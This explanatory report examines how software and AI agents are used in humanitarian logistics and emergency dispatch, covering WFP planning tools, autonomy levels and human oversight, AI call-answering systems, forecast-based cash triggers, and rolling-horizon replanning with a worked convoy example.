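# Autonomous AI in humanitarian logistics and emergency response: safety and accountability when plans change in real time

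## What does it mean for an AI to manage relief or emergency response?

Humanitarian logistics means buying, storing, moving and handing out relief goods, and managing the information needed to do so. Dispatch means deciding which ambulance, fire crew or police unit goes to which incident, and in what order. In both, people have to allocate scarce vehicles and supplies quickly, using incomplete information that keeps changing. The UN World Food Programme (WFP), which runs the largest humanitarian supply chain, reached 121 million people in 2025. According to *Supply chain*, WFP's account of its own work, around 70 percent of humanitarian funding goes on supply chains.

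Saying that an AI "manages" relief or emergency response can mean that it predicts how much flour a district will need, or that it hires the trucks. To tell these apart, readers need to know something about what the decisions are and who makes them now.

### One consignment of food

UN Geneva's *World News in Brief* (2025) reported that the Government of Indonesia gave WFP US$3.5 million in August 2025 to buy over 1,200 metric tons of fortified biscuits for school meals in Afghanistan. The donor's decision comes first and sets the country, the programme and the sum.

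WFP's procurement staff then buy the food. They keep a shortlist of inspected suppliers, put out a tender and sign a contract. In its review of 2018, WFP described the usual steps for shipping wheat from Romania to Taizz in Yemen. Inspectors check quality and quantity before loading, the ship takes ten days to reach Aden, and a second inspection follows. A mill grinds the wheat into flour, and trucks take the bags to a WFP warehouse and then to the warehouse of a "cooperating partner", the organisation that hands out the food.

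Renoux and Fenton's *The 15,000-km journey* follows 397 metric tons of biscuits shipped from Surabaya, Indonesia, to Karachi, Pakistan, from where trucks were to carry them into Afghanistan. When the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan closed, WFP's shipping officers redirected the cargo to Dubai, planning to send it across the Persian Gulf to Iran and onward by road. Then the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed too, and the logisticians found a land route. Twenty-one trucks drove from Dubai through Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Syria, Türkiye and Georgia to Azerbaijan, crossed the Caspian Sea by ferry to Turkmenistan and entered Afghanistan from the north. Renoux and Fenton credit people with both changes of plan and mention no software.

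WFP could choose the ports and roads, but it could not open the border, and every country on the new route had its own customs clearances, security assessments and transport permits. These limits follow from the rules for international relief. The UN General Assembly's 1991 resolution, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, gives the affected state the primary role in organising relief on its territory and says that aid should come with its consent. It urges neighbouring states to help with transit but does not require them to.

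The biscuits were WFP's own cargo. When many organisations need the same few trucks, aircraft or storage tents, the Logistics Cluster, a voluntary partnership of relief organisations led by WFP, may step in. It operates in a country only temporarily. The Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN relief official there, recommends activating it, and a group of agencies' emergency directors makes the final decision, according to the slides of the Logistics Cluster's *Global Logistics & Telecoms Meeting (GLM)* (2026). Cluster staff then pool information about roads and stocks and arrange shared transport and storage, but they do not decide whose cargo takes priority. Guidance from the Logistics Cluster (2024) leaves that decision to the national authorities, the Humanitarian Country Team (the heads of the UN agencies, charities and Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies in the country), or both. If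 no partner can supply a service the response needs, WFP must provide it, as long as donors pay for it. By 2026 the cluster had merged with the emergency telecommunications cluster, according to a paper for WFP's board (WFP, 2026).

Yet another organization usually handles the last stretch of delivery. WFP works with nearly 1,000 local partners, and according to Renoux's *How WFP's supply chain works to tackle hunger*, it delivers 75 percent of its assistance together with local charities. The partners' staff know which bridges are down and which villages have emptied, and they are there when the people in the queue do not match the list of names.

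### One emergency call

An emergency call goes through a similar chain in minutes. Details differ between countries and services, but the order is much the same. A call-taker answers, finds out where the incident is and takes a phone number in case the line drops. The call-taker then asks a fixed series of questions, such as whether the person is awake and breathing, and the answers determine a code for the type of problem and its urgency. The code goes into a computer-aided dispatch system, which lists open incidents alongside every crew's position and status and commonly proposes the nearest suitable crew.

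A dispatcher, often not the person who took the call, accepts the proposed crew or picks another, perhaps because the nearest ambulance is the last one left in that half of the city. The crew gets the address on a screen, acknowledges it and sets off. For a suspected cardiac arrest, many services send a crew before the call-taker has finished the questions, and the call-taker stays on the line to coach the caller through chest compressions. What the caller reports in those minutes can raise or lower the call's priority, and the dispatcher may divert the crew to a more serious call.

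Many dispatch decisions are made long before a call comes in. Doctors and managers write the questions and codes, governments set targets for response times, and dispatchers use their judgement for whatever these leave open. A caller can correct a mistake at once, whereas the pupil in Ghor province in the biscuit example cannot contact the person planning the convoy, and this difference matters for any automation.

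### How relief differs from commercial logistics

The software supermarkets use to move food works well and is a natural starting point for relief logistics, but some of its assumptions fail in an emergency. A shop can estimate demand from the previous day's sales. After an earthquake no such record exists, so WFP sends staff within 72 hours to assess needs, and the plan starts from their estimates of a population that may itself be moving. A road on the map may be flooded or behind a front line. In South Sudan in 2018, WFP airdropped 60,667 metric tons of food onto 81 drop zones, a method it uses only for places it cannot reach any other way.

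The deeper difference is that a family living on a monthly ration cannot change supplier. When a shopper finds an empty shelf and goes elsewhere, the shop loses money and notices. An aid agency loses no sales when its plan is bad, because the donor pays, so it may get no signal that anything is wrong. Giving people cash reduces this problem, but only where there is something to buy. In 2025 WFP paid out US$2.2 billion in cash and vouchers, which people spent in local shops.

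Relief agencies also work under principles that do not apply to retailers. The UN General Assembly named three in 1991. Agencies commonly take humanity to mean relieving suffering wherever it occurs, neutrality to mean taking no side in a conflict, and impartiality to mean helping according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first. The Assembly later added independence, which keeps relief separate from the political, economic or military aims of donors and governments.

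These principles rule out some plans that look efficient. A program told only to minimise the cost per ton would favour people who live near good roads, even if others are hungrier. The quickest road may be ruled out if using it means paying one army at its checkpoints. The need for the affected state's consent can also conflict with neutrality when that state is at war. People have to decide how to resolve that tension before a program can treat their decision as a limit on its plans.

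### Four kinds of software

A forecasting model uses past data to estimate future quantities, such as next month's rainfall, the number of people in a district who will need food by March, or the number of ambulance calls on a Friday night. Its output is a number or a probability, which has no effect until a person or another program uses it.

An optimiser is a program that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. In a typical food problem, it chooses how many tons go from each warehouse to each delivery point to minimise the sum of tons times kilometres, while ensuring that no warehouse ships more than it holds and every delivery point gets its allotment. WFP worked on a problem like this in the Indian district of Dhenkanal, where the public ration system serves 928,000 people. Officials had matched warehouses to delivery points by administrative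 boundary, even where another warehouse was closer. A better matching would shorten the average distance between them by 21 percent, though this saving was calculated in a proof of concept, not measured in practice.

A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, that releases money or starts an action once a forecast or index crosses it. For example, a donor and an agency might agree in January that if the forecast for a river passes a certain height, cash goes out to listed households the same day. Because they make that decision in January, there may be nothing left to decide when the water rises.

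The newest kind is the language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. If a border closed, such an agent might read the official notice, look up the stock in Dubai, run an optimiser over the remaining routes, write to several haulage firms and hire one. It can combine the other kinds of system and act on their results, so a bad forecast can lead to a signed contract. It can also take a far wider range of actions than a trigger, which carries out a single action that people specified in advance.

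### From advice to action

Whether software advises or manages depends more on what it may do on its own than on what kind of software it is. Engineers have graded this independence for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea work. People usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each action, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act and may intervene.

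*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay that reports no experiment, proposes a finer scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It argues that developers choose the level. The same model with the same tools can be set up at any of the five levels, and a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. The table applies the five roles to an imagined agent that helps a logistics officer with the biscuits in Dubai.

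| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up routes and prices on request; carries out nothing without approval | Plans the route and directs every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the bookings, and asks for knowledge and preferences | Answers, comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
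| 4. Approver | Plans and books alone; stops at obstacles it cannot clear and at actions marked as consequential | Supplies a missing password, signs off a large contract |
| 5. Observer | Plans, books and rebooks alone, working round obstacles | Reads the activity log; can only shut the agent off |

The role names can be misleading. An approver in this scheme approves only what the agent brings forward, so a strict human in the loop, who approves every action, belongs nearer the top of the table. An observer has less power than many people on the loop, who can stop or correct a single action without shutting down the whole system. The "consultant" is the human in this scheme, but in another that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside it, the consultant is the AI, and the human calls on it.

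Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. The distinction is useful in relief, where a trigger that can do only one thing may act without anyone's approval, while an agent with access to every booking system may still have to wait for a signature.

The "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another program. In relief, it will normally be a logistics officer or a dispatcher. The people who need the aid and are harmed by the system's errors hold none of the five roles. A system can keep its user in close control while giving these people no say.

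Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for high-stakes tasks that require expertise, and the approver's role for large numbers of decisions where an error does little harm. Rerouting a convoy involves both kinds of work, since most of its choices are small but a few determine whether children eat. The agent would have to recognise those few in order to stop and ask, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

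### Speed and the time for checking

The harm caused by delay creates pressure to move towards the bottom of the table. Responders to a cardiac arrest have only minutes to act. Delays in food aid also do harm. KabulNow's *Strait of Hormuz Closure Triples Aid Costs, Delays Food Deliveries to Afghanistan* (2026) reports that, according to John Aylieff, WFP's director for Afghanistan, the closure had tripled the cost of delivering food there and added about three weeks, and children were going hungry as a result. In another board paper, WFP warned that late action on "emergency" hunger, the fourth of five phases on the international scale, leads to severe acute malnutrition and more expensive treatment.

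Software can reduce this delay by cutting the hours or days people spend looking for a route, and it can search again whenever the news changes. It cannot remove all of the delay. One of the convoy's drivers told Renoux and Fenton of a line of trucks nearly 30 km long at the Caspian ferry, and no program would have shortened it.

Software speeds up planning more than it speeds up checking. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a revised convoy plan by calling the border post and confirming that the warehouse holds what the database lists. Two revisions a day would take twenty minutes to check, but twelve an hour would require two hours of checking every hour. The officer could then give each plan half the attention it needs, approve every second plan unread, or hold plans back and lose the speed the agency bought the software for.

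## What do deployed systems decide today, and what is left to people?

Most software used in relief today proposes a plan, and staff then have to buy the food or hire the truck. Emergency call centres go further and often let software handle routine calls from start to finish. Nearly all the published results come from the organisations that run these systems, so it matters how they produced their figures.

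### WFP's planning software

SCOUT has a broader scope than any of WFP's other planning tools. It optimises the "upstream" part of the supply chain, meaning everything that happens before food reaches the country that needs it. Using market data and a model of WFP's global network, it proposes where to buy, store and send food. These choices depend on one another. Maize from a distant port may be cheaper per ton but cost more once freight is included, and stock sent to one country is no longer available to its neighbour. An optimiser can search through far more combinations than the handful a planner can compare with a spreadsheet.

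WFP describes SCOUT's output as insights for planners at headquarters and in the regional bureaux. The system therefore advises them, but WFP does not say who approves a plan or how often planners reject one.

In its innovation review for 2025, WFP credits SCOUT with saving US$6.2 million "in only 18 months". On SCOUT's project page, WFP reports the same total over two years: US$2 million in 2024, when planners used SCOUT to replan WFP's stocks of a single commodity in West Africa, and US$4.2 million in 2025. WFP also claims there that emergency planning now takes one day instead of two weeks, and that quick replanning in 2023 helped to avoid a month-long break in nutrition programmes for 270,000 people.

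Savings depend on what WFP would have paid under the plan its staff would have made without SCOUT, and the project page does not give that figure. The page also lists a 10 percent "efficiency gain", which the annual review describes as a 10 percent cut in planning costs, although these are different quantities. The claim that SCOUT could save more than US$25 million a year is a forecast that assumes much wider use.

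SCOUT's saving in 2024 was about 0.02 percent of the US$9.8 billion WFP had that year. WFP estimates that the full US$6.2 million would feed 300,000 people for a month, so the saving is worthwhile. But ordinary changes in food and fuel prices would hide a saving of this size, and nobody could confirm it from WFP's total costs.

WFP calls Prisma a control tower, a commercial logistics term for software that gathers supply data in one place and warns of problems. Prisma uses records from separate WFP units and systems to forecast where food will run out or expire, and it can recommend a different source or means of transport. Planners in 44 country offices use it and decide what to do about its warnings.

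WFP reports savings of US$2.37 million and 26,356 staff hours for 2025, based on confirmed submissions from 12 of those offices. The hours come to about 2,200 per office, slightly more than one full-time job. In Afghanistan, staff used to need 15 days to produce a food supply plan that they issued every two weeks, so each plan was out of date by the time they finished it. They now need two days.

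Some of the other figures are harder to accept. WFP reports an efficiency gain of US$145,000 in Pakistan in under three months. Avoiding unnecessary transport saved US$57,000 of that. The remaining US$88,000 is the estimated value of 448 staff hours, or about US$196 an hour, a rate WFP does not explain. In Nigeria, food losses fell from 159 metric tons to none in the 15 months after the operation began using Prisma. There is no comparison with a similar office that went without the software, so other changes there may account for part of the drop.

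The third tool, Route the Meals, designs delivery networks inside a country. It uses data on warehouses, delivery sites, trucks and access limits to generate warehouse locations and truck routes. By July 2024 WFP had piloted it in nine countries, and WFP puts the efficiency gains from the first three pilots at US$373,000. In Haiti, new warehouse sites and routes for school meals shortened the total distance travelled by 24 percent. In El Salvador, WFP gave the government recommendations for delivering to thousands of schools and expected them to cut the cost of the last stretch of delivery by 36 percent. The government had its own fleet and could ignore the advice, so the 36 percent remains a projection.

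### What WFP's evaluators found

An independent evaluation of WFP's supply chain road map for 2022–2025 provides a partial check on these claims. WFP's Office of Evaluation commissioned it, and WFP (2026) published the summary for its board in January. The evaluators interviewed more than 250 people and used supply chain data from 2019 onwards. Their summary doesn't name any of the three tools, so it can't confirm or refute the savings claimed for each, but it does show whether WFP as a whole moved in the direction the claims imply.

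The average time to move food from a WFP warehouse to the partner that hands it out fell from 3.63 to 2.68 days, and the evaluators found that investments in technology had simplified staff workloads. That fits Prisma's claim about hours. But the evaluators listed technology as one of several causes of the efficiency gains, and found that the strength of a country's own markets and systems influenced costs more than anything else.

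Buying early also saved time and money. Country offices received supplies in 49 days on average through a facility that lets WFP buy food before donors' money arrives, compared with about 143 days through other channels. They also saved an average of US$66 a ton compared with direct purchases. WFP's planners in West Africa use SCOUT partly to decide which food to buy and store in advance, so some of the money SCOUT appears to save may come from the financing that makes early purchases possible. Good software may help planners use that financing well, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

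The evaluators criticised how the tools fit together. Some country offices found that headquarters' software did not meet their needs and built their own Excel sheets, against WFP's guidelines. Staff had to reconcile these sheets by hand after the response. An optimiser that reads only the central records would miss any data held only in those sheets until someone entered it.

The evaluators also found that country offices had little direction on how to balance cost, speed, quality and risk. An optimiser needs those trade-offs stated as numbers before it can score a plan. If managers have not decided how much extra they would pay to deliver a day earlier, whoever sets up the software decides for them. The evaluators credited supply chain staff with overcoming the fragmented systems through problem solving and constant communication, which none of the three tools takes over.

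### A truck with its driver elsewhere

The Sherp is a Ukrainian amphibious truck with giant wheels. It can cross swamps and flooded rivers and climb obstacles a metre high. WFP drivers already use it in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda. After several drivers died, WFP asked the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to make a version that a person can steer remotely. According to an AFP report in *Dawn*, the driver would sit in a converted shipping container in a safe area and take control for the last and most dangerous part of the journey.

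AI helps process images and other data from the truck's cameras and sensors. The driver decides where the truck goes. DLR has tested it in Germany, and field tests in Uganda are due in 2028, so there are no results from relief work yet. Bernhard Kowatsch, who heads WFP's innovation accelerator, expects the truck to reach people nobody could otherwise reach.

Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project at DLR, told AFP that his team could make the truck fully autonomous but that a human has to stay in the loop. The truck will work in places without streets or lanes, where hungry people sometimes swarm aid trucks. He thinks no autonomous algorithm will ever handle that safely, though he offered no test results to support this prediction. His more immediate point, that a human is needed now, is still strong. The driver has to judge what a crowd is about to do, because the truck may be looted if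 it stops and may kill someone if it keeps moving. The Uganda tests will also have to establish whether a person can make that judgment through a camera.

Other humanitarian tools at the same summit only supplied information. DISHA, a UN initiative with partners including Google and McKinsey, has one project that uses anonymised phone data to detect where people are fleeing and another that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. Relief staff then decide where to go.

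### Money released by a rule

Setting up and running a trigger usually takes six steps:

1. A government, relief agencies and a fund choose a hazard and a place, such as floods on one river. They study past floods to find a forecast level that would have given warning of the worst.
2. They write down the threshold, the forecast they will use and how many days ahead it must look.
3. They agree what each agency will do and what it will cost, and the fund sets the money aside.
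4. Agency staff list the households likely to need help and arrange a way to pay them.
5. Forecasters run their model as usual, and a person or program compares each forecast with the threshold.
6. Once a forecast crosses it, the fund releases the money and the agencies start work.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had a plan of this kind with three UN agencies for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. The agencies would get ready when a forecast about ten days ahead crossed one threshold, and start the distribution when a forecast about five days ahead crossed a second. On 4 July 2020 a forecast crossed the first threshold, and the fund released about US$5.2 million within hours. WFP then sent each listed household 4,500 taka (about US$53) by mobile phone before the flood peaked.

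In such a scheme, the rule can trigger a payment before anyone makes a new judgement about the disaster. An official may still have to sign the transfer, but only checks whether the forecast crossed the threshold. Donors therefore don't spend days debating how bad the flood will be, but an error in the threshold can lead directly to an error in the payment. Specialists call the risk that the index won't match the real loss "basis risk", and some triggers have failed in this way.

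The software may do no more than compare two numbers. Agency staff still have to correct the lists, help people whose phones do not work and hear complaints from people the plan left out.

### Calls answered by software

In the United States, a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42 percent of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). This figure includes centres that are only considering a purchase, so the share with a working system must be lower. Respondents thought that centres should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

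The San Diego County Sheriff's Office followed that order. In March 2026 it put an AI service called Hyper on its non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. The same operators answer this line and 911. Hyper listens to the caller, asks follow-up questions and then gives an answer, texts a link or transfers the call, without a person approving each step. Hyper transfers the call to a 911 operator if the caller asks for one, if the matter sounds like an emergency, or if the software cannot work out what to do.

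Staff spent six months testing Hyper. They gave the company tens of thousands of recorded calls so it could learn local place names and speech, and they tried to confuse it. According to Police1, the system then answered live calls for five minutes at a time, later ten, and eventually a few hours, while staff listened and could intervene. The office left it on around the clock only after it had handled the 12 busiest hours of the day.

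After the first week, the office reported that almost 20 percent of non-emergency calls had not needed a 911 dispatcher, so most callers still ended up with a person. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) gives the only detailed comparison of waiting times. On one Tuesday, callers the system passed to dispatchers waited 128 seconds on average, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. This is weak evidence because it covers only two days, and staffing and the number of calls may have differed. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the centre, later said that waits had halved and that 911 calls were also being answered faster, though the office was still collecting data.

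Dispatchers in San Diego do not need the AI's permission to send a deputy, though some worried that they would. Rowley regretted not explaining the system to them better.

Craighead County, Arkansas, gave its agent, Lezle, a somewhat larger role. Police in Jonesboro, the county's main city, first tried it for two days in September 2026. Like Hyper, it can transfer callers to other offices and text them links. It can also enter a call into the dispatch system so that an officer can be sent, according to the local news site Jonesboro Right Now. Dispatchers monitor the calls and can take one over at any time.

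When Lezle had been in regular use for nearly two months, the local broadcaster K8 News reported that it had cut dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56 percent over 30 days. Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, relays that report and adds that the agent took close to 5,000 calls, many of them about records or warrants. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, said it had saved 70 hours of work. If those hours fall in the same 30 days, the whole centre saved a little over two hours a day, which is useful but sounds smaller than 56 percent.

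Summers also described an early fault in which Lezle told some callers reporting a car crash to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Dispatchers took the problem to their managers, who fix such errors themselves or pass them to the programmer. Lezle hands a call over immediately when it detects certain words. Summers named "emergency", "breathing" and "fire", none of which a driver would use by saying only "I've had an accident".

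The error also shows that the reported reduction in workload can include mishandled calls. A crash caller who accepts the online form never reaches a dispatcher, so the call counts towards the reduction just as a well-handled question about a warrant does. Someone would have to listen to a sample of the calls the agent closed by itself to know whether callers got what they needed.

Some centres have staff check the AI's work. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County* (2026) reports that an employee in the Minnesota county will review every call the AI handles before notifying first responders. In Lake County, Indiana, a staff member checks the work of an agent called AVA, which took more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. At one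 minute per call, checking all of them, about 190 a day, would take more than three hours of staff time daily, which the figures for time saved may not include.

San Diego keeps AI off its 911 line, but New Orleans has allowed it there for two years under tight conditions. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes them. The software answers a 911 call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, puts the caller back in the queue for a human. A caller who says yes hears that responders know about the crash, and that anyone involved or with more information should stay on the line, while others may hang up.

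The district calls this a success but gives no figures. Its rules guard well against misheard speech, since an unclear answer sends the call to a person. They guard less well against a caller who has seen a second crash on the same block and mistakes it for the one the software describes.

In Snohomish County, Washington, a person answers every 911 call while a program called CORA listens. CORA checks off the details the call-taker has collected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. It never speaks to the caller. Even where software answers the call first, people still choose which crew to send. Police chief Christopher Ramos writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that an AI dispatcher is closer than many people think, but not yet here.

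### AI that no agency installed

Aid workers also use AI on their own initiative. In 2025 two non-profits, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, published *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?*, a survey of 2,539 aid workers. It found that 93 percent had used AI tools, while 22 percent worked under a formal policy on them. People who use AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so the 93 percent figure may be too high for the whole sector.

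Many respondents may have used a tool only to tidy up an email. But a logistics officer can ask a chatbot to compare suppliers and paste the answer into a plan. The officer then submits the plan under their own name, and the manager who approves it may not know that the comparison came from a chatbot.

### Where each system stands

The table places each system on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, which runs from operator to observer. They designed the scale for agents that plan, so simpler systems fit it only roughly.

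| System | What it does without approval | What people do | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, Prisma, Route the Meals | Compute plans, forecasts and warnings | Choose the plan; buy, store and move the food | Operator |
| Sherp truck (in testing) | Processes sensor data | Steer from a control room | Operator |
| CORA, Snohomish County | Ticks off details during a 911 call | Talk to the caller, send the crew | Operator |
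| Call agent, Anoka County | Holds the conversation and records it | Review every call before alerting responders | Approver, for every call |
| Hyper, San Diego County | Answers, informs and transfers callers | Take the calls it passes on; send deputies | Approver |
| Lezle, Craighead County | The same, and enters calls for dispatch | Watch, take over any call, send officers | Approver, with more control over single calls |
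| Crash-call tool, New Orleans | Tells callers that responders know of a crash | Take every call without a "yes" | Approver |
| Disaster trigger | Starts the release of money at the threshold | Write the rule beforehand; deliver the aid | Observer, once the rule is in force |

None of these systems runs a relief operation alone, and the agencies and reporters describing them mention no AI that does. The trigger comes closest to acting without people, but it only releases money. SCOUT works on a far larger problem, but WFP staff must act on its plan before any food moves.

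## How does a system change a plan while it is being carried out?

A relief plan starts to go out of date as soon as the trucks leave. Roads close, needs change, and some incoming reports are wrong. An agency that doesn't revise its plan until the plan is finished will deliver food to the wrong places, but if it revises the plan at every piece of news, it may deliver very little because its trucks keep turning round. Factories faced the same problem decades ago. According to Karl Inderfurth of the University of Magdeburg, their standard planning systems generally handle it by rolling-horizon replanning, in which they plan many steps ahead, carry out the first, and then plan again.

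### Planning far ahead, acting one step at a time

*An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* sets out the basic cycle. In a relief operation that replans daily, it would run like this:

1. Staff enter the latest stocks, truck positions and estimates of need.
2. An optimiser computes a plan for the days ahead.
3. The agency carries out today's part of the plan and nothing else.
4. The next morning the cycle starts again, and the plan reaches one day further into the future.

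In the second step, the optimiser searches for the plan x with the lowest score:

Score(x) = E[U(x)] + c · K(x) + λ · D(x, x′)

- x is a candidate plan, listing every shipment on each of the next H days. H is the planning horizon.
- U(x) is the unmet need under that plan, in tonne-days. One metric ton that arrives one day late adds one tonne-day.
- E[…] is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability given today's information.
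- K(x) is the transport cost in dollars, and c is the number of tonne-days of delay the agency would accept to save one dollar.
- x′ is the plan now in force, and D(x, x′) is the number of tons that the new plan would send to a different place or on a different day.
- λ (lambda) is the charge for each of those tons, in tonne-days. If λ is zero, the old plan has no influence on the new one. If it is very high, the optimiser keeps the old plan whatever the news.

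Someone has to set c and λ before the program can run, and in the WFP country offices that lacked direction on such trade-offs, perhaps nobody had decided what c should be. The formula also gives a ton for one town the same weight as a ton for another, which is itself a decision about who gets help first.

Planning ten days ahead is useful even if the system carries out only the first day, because the best decision today depends on what comes later. A truck that leaves for a distant town this morning, for example, won't be at the depot on Thursday. *An Analytic Framework* found that in a simple mathematical model, costs fell steadily as the planning horizon grew longer. In practice, however, forecasts are less accurate for later days, and longer plans take more time to compute.

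Researchers have so far tested the method on hurricane relief only in computer experiments. *Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Methods for Adaptive Disaster Relief Logistics Planning* (2022) compares it with a static plan, which fixes in advance how many supplies to place near the coast in every period. If the storm develops very differently from the forecast, the static plan leaves a large shortage or surplus. The rolling version solves a new problem in each period and commits only to the current period's shipments.

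*A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) shows that planning over a longer horizon takes more computing time. Its main results use five periods. With 15, the solver took so long that the researchers accepted plans within 1 percent of the best possible and allowed 15 minutes for each round of replanning. An agency that replans every hour has to make a similar compromise, because its drivers can't wait for the best possible plan.

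### Plan nervousness

Frequent replanning has its own drawbacks. Operations researchers use the word "nervousness" for frequent plan changes caused by small or false changes in the input. In *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000) assign separate fixed charges to adding and cancelling a factory production run, and a per-unit charge to changing the size of a run that stays. They assume that charges for changes in the next few periods are at least as high as those for later changes.

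This is a more detailed version of λ · D, and it is easy to apply to relief. Hiring an extra truck, cancelling a truck and changing a truck's load each have a different cost, and cancelling tomorrow's truck usually costs more than cancelling next month's.

Kazan and colleagues cite earlier work that lists changed forecasts, failed suppliers and errors in the records among the causes of nervousness. A less obvious cause is that each new day entering the planning horizon can alter the best plan for the days before it, even if no forecast changes. Suppose the plan sends a half-empty truck north on Wednesday. On Tuesday, another small delivery in the north, due the following week, enters the horizon, and the optimiser holds back Wednesday's truck to combine the loads. A village that expected food on Wednesday has to wait, although nobody made a mistake or received bad news.

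This is worse when two routes cost nearly the same. If one costs $4,000 and the other $4,010, a fuel price correction that adds $20 to the first reverses the choice. The agency saves $10 but has to apply for new permits. Even with a small λ, the optimiser would have kept the first route.

Changing one part of a plan can also disrupt others. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, a study of factory planning software, points out that a change in the size or timing of an order at one level can force changes at others. In relief, a new delivery date may affect the mill, the customs clearance, the partner's staff and the families expecting food on Tuesday. If those families walk for half a day to an empty distribution point, the harm to them won't appear in the agency's accounts, so whoever sets λ has to include it deliberately.

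Kazan and colleagues note that once a schedule rolls forward, a simple rule of thumb can often outperform an algorithm that finds the exact best schedule for a given forecast. This is because the algorithm optimises for a forecast that is about to change.

### The freeze window

A freeze window is a period before execution in which software may no longer change a planned action. Lin (1994) describes two settings that managers choose together. The replanning interval is how often a new plan is computed, and the frozen interval is how many periods of that plan are locked each time. With daily replanning and a two-day freeze, the software could revise everything from the third day on, while drivers and partners could rely on the plan for the first two days.

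A freeze blocks every automatic change to the plan, good or bad, while a penalty on changes allows those with a large enough expected gain. A freeze is easy to explain to a haulage firm but dangerous if a bridge collapses, so agencies need someone who can override it.

Factory simulations suggest that freezing part of a plan can add little cost. In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing particular orders worked better than freezing a period of time. Kazan and colleagues report that in the simulations in *A Comparison of Strategies*, freezing and charging for changes both made schedules significantly more stable.

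These factory results may not apply to disaster relief. The simulations counted the costs of production and stock, whereas a late relief delivery can leave people hungry. Needs after an earthquake can also change more in a day than a factory's orders do in a month. The finding that half the planning horizon can be frozen at little cost is therefore a reason for relief agencies to test freeze windows, but it doesn't establish how long those windows should be.

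*Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) also models a factory, and tries to keep the plan stable without a long freeze. It replans every period and locks only one period at a time, the most reactive setting, which according to the paper risks nervousness. To counter that, the optimiser must choose production quantities that stay the same across the demand scenarios in the model, so that any one scenario has less influence on the plan.

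### When should two trucks turn back?

A hypothetical case shows what is at stake in a single change of plan. Ten trucks carry 10 metric tons each. Towns A and B are each two days from the depot, on separate roads. Under the plan, six trucks take 60 tons to A and four take 40 tons to B.

On day 1, with every truck halfway, a report comes in that the needs are reversed, with A needing 40 tons and B needing 60. Two of the trucks bound for A could turn back, pass the depot on day 2 and reach B on day 4. If they carry on and the report is true, they reach A on day 2 with 20 tons it does not need, then have to drive back through the depot and reach B on day 6.

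| Is the report true? | If the trucks carry on, 20 tons arrive | If they turn back on day 1, 20 tons arrive | Effect of turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At B on day 6 | At B on day 4 | Gain of 40 tonne-days |
| No, and a correction comes on day 2 | At A on day 2 | At A on day 4 | Loss of 40 tonne-days |
| No, and the drivers find out at B on day 4 | At A on day 2 | At A on day 8 | Loss of 120 tonne-days |

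Let p be the probability that the report is true. If an error in the report would be discovered on day 2, turning back gains an average of 40p − 40(1 − p) tonne-days, so the trucks should turn back only if p is above 50 percent. If the error would not be discovered until day 4, the average gain is 40p − 120(1 − p), and p must be above 75 percent.

The same report can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on how quickly someone can check it. If a logistics officer thinks the report is 70 percent likely to be true, turning back loses 8 tonne-days on average without a check, but gains 16 if a colleague in B can confirm or deny the report by phone on day 2. The trucks don't have to wait for the answer, since they can drive to the depot in the meantime and then take the correct road.

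A penalty for changing the plan also raises the threshold. If λ is half a tonne-day per tonne, redirecting 20 tonnes carries a penalty of 10 tonne-days. In the case where a correction comes on day 2, the report must then be at least 62.5 percent likely to be true, up from 50 percent. The higher threshold protects drivers and partners from changes that would hardly help anyone.

Repeated reversals are worse than the table suggests. If the drivers of the two trucks turn back on day 1, learn at the depot on day 2 that the report was false, and set out for A again, on day 3 they are back where they were on day 1. If they turn back again after a second report, they will have driven for four days and delivered nothing, although each decision may have been the best one given the information available. Freezing the route at departure would prevent this, but it would give up the 40 tonne-days when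 the first report is true.

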